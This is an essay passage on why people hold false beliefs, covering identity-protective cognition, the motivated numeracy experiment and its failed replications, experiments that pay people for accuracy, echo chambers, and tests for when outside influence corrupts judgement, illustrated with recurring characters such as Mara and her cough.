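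The amount of insincerity also varies with the subject. In *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, Berinsky (2017) used several methods to discourage expressive answers about political rumours, such as the claim that Obama is a Muslim, and found little evidence that people were giving such answers. Graham and Yair (2023) concluded that people who say there was fraud in the 2020 election seem to mean it. In their review *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, John Bullock and Gabriel Lenz think that the different answers given by supporters of different parties often don't reflect sincere and considered beliefs, but that it is hard to tell what they do reflect.

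Malka and Adelman doubt that people's willingness to admit facts for money matters much for politics. In their view, people hold factual beliefs partly to justify loyalties they already have, and can replace one justification with another. A voter who is paid $2 to answer correctly may admit that unemployment fell, but then decide that the president doesn't deserve the credit. If so, correcting a false belief needn't change the judgement it seemed to support. One would have to examine the loyalty, which paying for facts doesn't do.

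### Reasoning that protects membership

Unlike Carla, Dan believes what he says. The law professor Dan Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition, in which people fit their reading of the evidence to the prevailing view in a group they depend on. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested the idea on 1,111 American adults using a small table of invented results.

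| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the new skin cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream were more likely to get worse. The rash got worse for 75 of the 298 users, about 25 per cent, and for 21 of the 128 non-users, about 16 per cent. The cream can seem to help because many more users got better than got worse, and more users than non-users got better, but far more people used it. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, or saw them presented as rises and falls in crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns.

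Across all versions, 59 per cent of people gave the wrong answer. In the skin-cream versions, people who were good with numbers did better, and politics made no real difference. In the gun versions, being good with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. Among people who got seven questions right on a test of numerical skill, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics didn't. Among people who got three right, the gap was 25 points. Both gaps are estimates from a statistical model, and the 20-point difference between them has a margin of error of 16 points.

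Kahan and colleagues argue that the numerate people accepted the easy answer when they liked it and otherwise did the arithmetic. They also argue that this can make sense for the individual. One voter's opinion about guns or the climate has almost no effect on the crime rate or the weather, but she can lose friends, respect and even work if her group rejects it. When everyone reasons this way, however, a society fails to agree on facts that all its groups need. As with the wasted Sunday afternoon, the outcome may be worse for every group than if they had all followed the evidence.

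We can accept all this and still say the individual believer is mistaken. The argument shows that she has a reason to want the belief, but not that the belief fits the table. It also applies only where being wrong does the believer no harm. Dan's opinion about coughs may do him little harm while he is healthy, but if Mara adopts it, it may lead to lung damage.

The result also has an explanation that gives less support to Kahan's theory. A person who already has good evidence that bans reduce crime may sensibly check a table more carefully when its result is surprising, and the experiment compared people by their politics without separating out the evidence they already had. The gun version also raises doubts that the cream version doesn't, because cities that ban handguns may differ from other cities in many ways. Participants were asked only which cities were more likely to see crime fall,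 but some may have answered whether bans cause crime to fall.

More seriously, the result may not be reliable. According to *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, several later studies failed to find that numerical skill increases political bias. They include *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), whose researchers fixed their plan in advance, and a modified version by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*. Kahan and Peters replied to the first failed replications in 2017, but a 2023 study that took account of complaints about the earlier replications also failed to find the effect. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the claim that clever people are especially good at fooling themselves.

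Other evidence supports the simpler claim that wanting a group's approval can make people less accurate. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, paying people to judge correctly whether political headlines were true reduced partisan bias by about 30 per cent. Rewarding them for picking out headlines their political allies would like made their judgements of truth less accurate.

### Mistakes that aren't innocent

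In an online discussion of the hope that later generations will correct our moral errors, one commenter objects that many of these errors aren't "innocent" mistakes that anybody would be glad to have pointed out, as people with this hope usually imagine. The commenter thinks people hold certain false beliefs because the beliefs bring them status within their group, and that this status discourages them from examining what they believe. One example is an intelligent and successful acquaintance of the commenter who thought that COVID vaccines would kill two thirds of everyone. In the past, people also gained status by publicly protecting their beliefs, for example by going to church constantly and refusing to talk to sceptics. The commenter worries that people will one day seek status by asking AI systems to make their beliefs permanent.

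If this is right, it is another reason to doubt that a mistake is whatever a person would later retract. Dan might never retract his view of doctors, because he couldn't consider it calmly without first giving up his place in the group. His refusal to reconsider would show how much the belief matters to him, but not whether he is right about coughs.

But the argument doesn't show that beliefs that bring status are false. A chemist gains status among chemists by holding the accepted view of the periodic table, which is correct. Chemists also honour people who prove the accepted view wrong, at least eventually, whereas Dan's friends would be unlikely to honour him for finding that doctors save lives. And some people avoid sceptics because they are tired of arguing, not because they fear the truth.

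### When outside influence spoils a judgement

People learn nearly everything they know partly from others, so outside influence can't always spoil a judgement. Philosophers who write about manipulation have proposed several ways to tell when it does.

One proposal is that an influence is bad if it bypasses a person's reasons. This correctly counts hypnosis as bad, but it misses the syrup seller, who gave Elif figures and let her draw a sensible conclusion from them. It also counts some influences as bad even though they may help. If Mara's sister shows her a frightening photograph of a diseased lung, the photograph affects Mara through fear rather than argument, but it may make her think about eight weeks of coughing that she had pushed out of her mind.

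Another proposed test is whether the influence would fail if the person knew about it. The seller's would, because Elif wouldn't believe figures she knew he had invented. But a mathematics teacher who makes a deliberate error on the board for her pupils to find also relies on their not knowing, and she improves their judgement. And some bad influences work even when the person knows about them. The chocolate buyers could see someone spin the wheel, and the number still changed what they would pay. Ben may agree with his friends even though he knows that they will laugh at him.

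We could instead ask whether the influence tracks the truth, meaning it would have pushed the other way if the facts had been different. If a doctor examined Mara, his advice would depend on what he heard in her chest, whereas the seller would have told Elif the same thing about any cough. This test also gives the right result for Ben, whose friends would have laughed whatever was wrong with him, and for the teacher, whose trick leads her pupils to the correct answer.

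One qualification is that only what the listener relies on has to track the truth. A campaigner against smoking would say that smoking is harmful whatever the latest study found, so her word alone is poor evidence. But if she hands over a sound study, the study is good evidence, because its results depended on what happened to the smokers.

Even with this qualification, the test doesn't cover everything that is wrong with manipulation. Suppose Mara's sister, a nurse, recognises that Mara's cough is dangerous and invents a dead colleague to scare her into seeing a doctor. She wouldn't have told this story if the cough were harmless, so her influence tracks the truth, and Mara ends up with a correct belief. Mara could still resent the lie when she found out, and an influence's dependence on concealment matters for whether someone has wronged her. But to decide if she is in error, we need to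 know whether the influence has made her judgement unreliable, and that depends more on whether it tracks the truth.

### Reasonable beliefs from polluted evidence

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Bad Beliefs* (2022) that many people who reject well-established science are reasoning quite well. Almost nobody can check the evidence on vaccines or the climate, so people have to rely on others who seem competent and well-meaning, which is usually rational. But if false experts, paid campaigns and dishonest news make it hard to tell who is reliable, a person can follow the evidence she has and end up believing something false. Levy compares such evidence to a polluted environment and thinks cleaning it up would do more good than teaching people to think critically.

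In a 2020 paper, C. Thi Nguyen describes one way a group can produce this pollution. He distinguishes echo chambers from epistemic bubbles. People in a bubble don't hear from the other side, so a few good articles may be enough to burst it, whereas people in an echo chamber hear the other side but have learned from their group not to trust it. If Mara's friends have warned her that doctors will always find something wrong so they can sell treatment, a diagnosis will seem to confirm the warning, and more information from doctors will deepen her distrust. Nguyen points out that someone who grows up in an echo chamber might reason carefully and honestly and still never get out, because she reasons from what the wrong people tell her.

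Levy and Nguyen describe errors that may not be mistakes, because the believer may have done all she could with her evidence. This account plausibly fits Ben, and also Elif if the seller's figures were good forgeries. The failed replications of Kahan's experiment support it slightly, because they weaken one reason for blaming people's motives.

The payment experiments, though, show the limits of this defence. If a dollar or a polite request makes a person's answer more accurate, she already had better information than she was using, so pollution can't be the whole explanation. People can also sometimes recognise a bad source without being experts. Elif didn't need to understand medical statistics to see that the man telling her to avoid doctors was selling cough syrup.

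### What Mara could have noticed

Four friends told Mara that she didn't need a doctor for her cough. Suppose she began with no opinion either way, and each friend has a 60 per cent chance of being right about such things. If all four had reached their views separately, their agreement would make it about 84 per cent likely that she didn't need a doctor. If three were only repeating the fourth, it would be 60 per cent likely. If they would all have said the same about any cough, she would learn nothing about her lungs from their agreement.

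Whether she made a mistake in trusting them therefore depends on what she knew about how they came to agree. If they had always seemed thoughtful and independent, her trust was reasonable, and the error she picked up was theirs or the syrup seller's. But if she had noticed over the years that nobody in the group admitted to seeing a doctor, and that they laughed at anyone who did, she had good reason to discount what they said at dinner, and her wish to be liked may explain why she didn't.

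Mara could also have asked her friends what they did about their own coughs. A friend who says that coughs clear up by themselves is stating the group's opinion, which is easy to do. If Mara had asked Carla in private about her cough last winter, Carla might have said that she went to the doctor.
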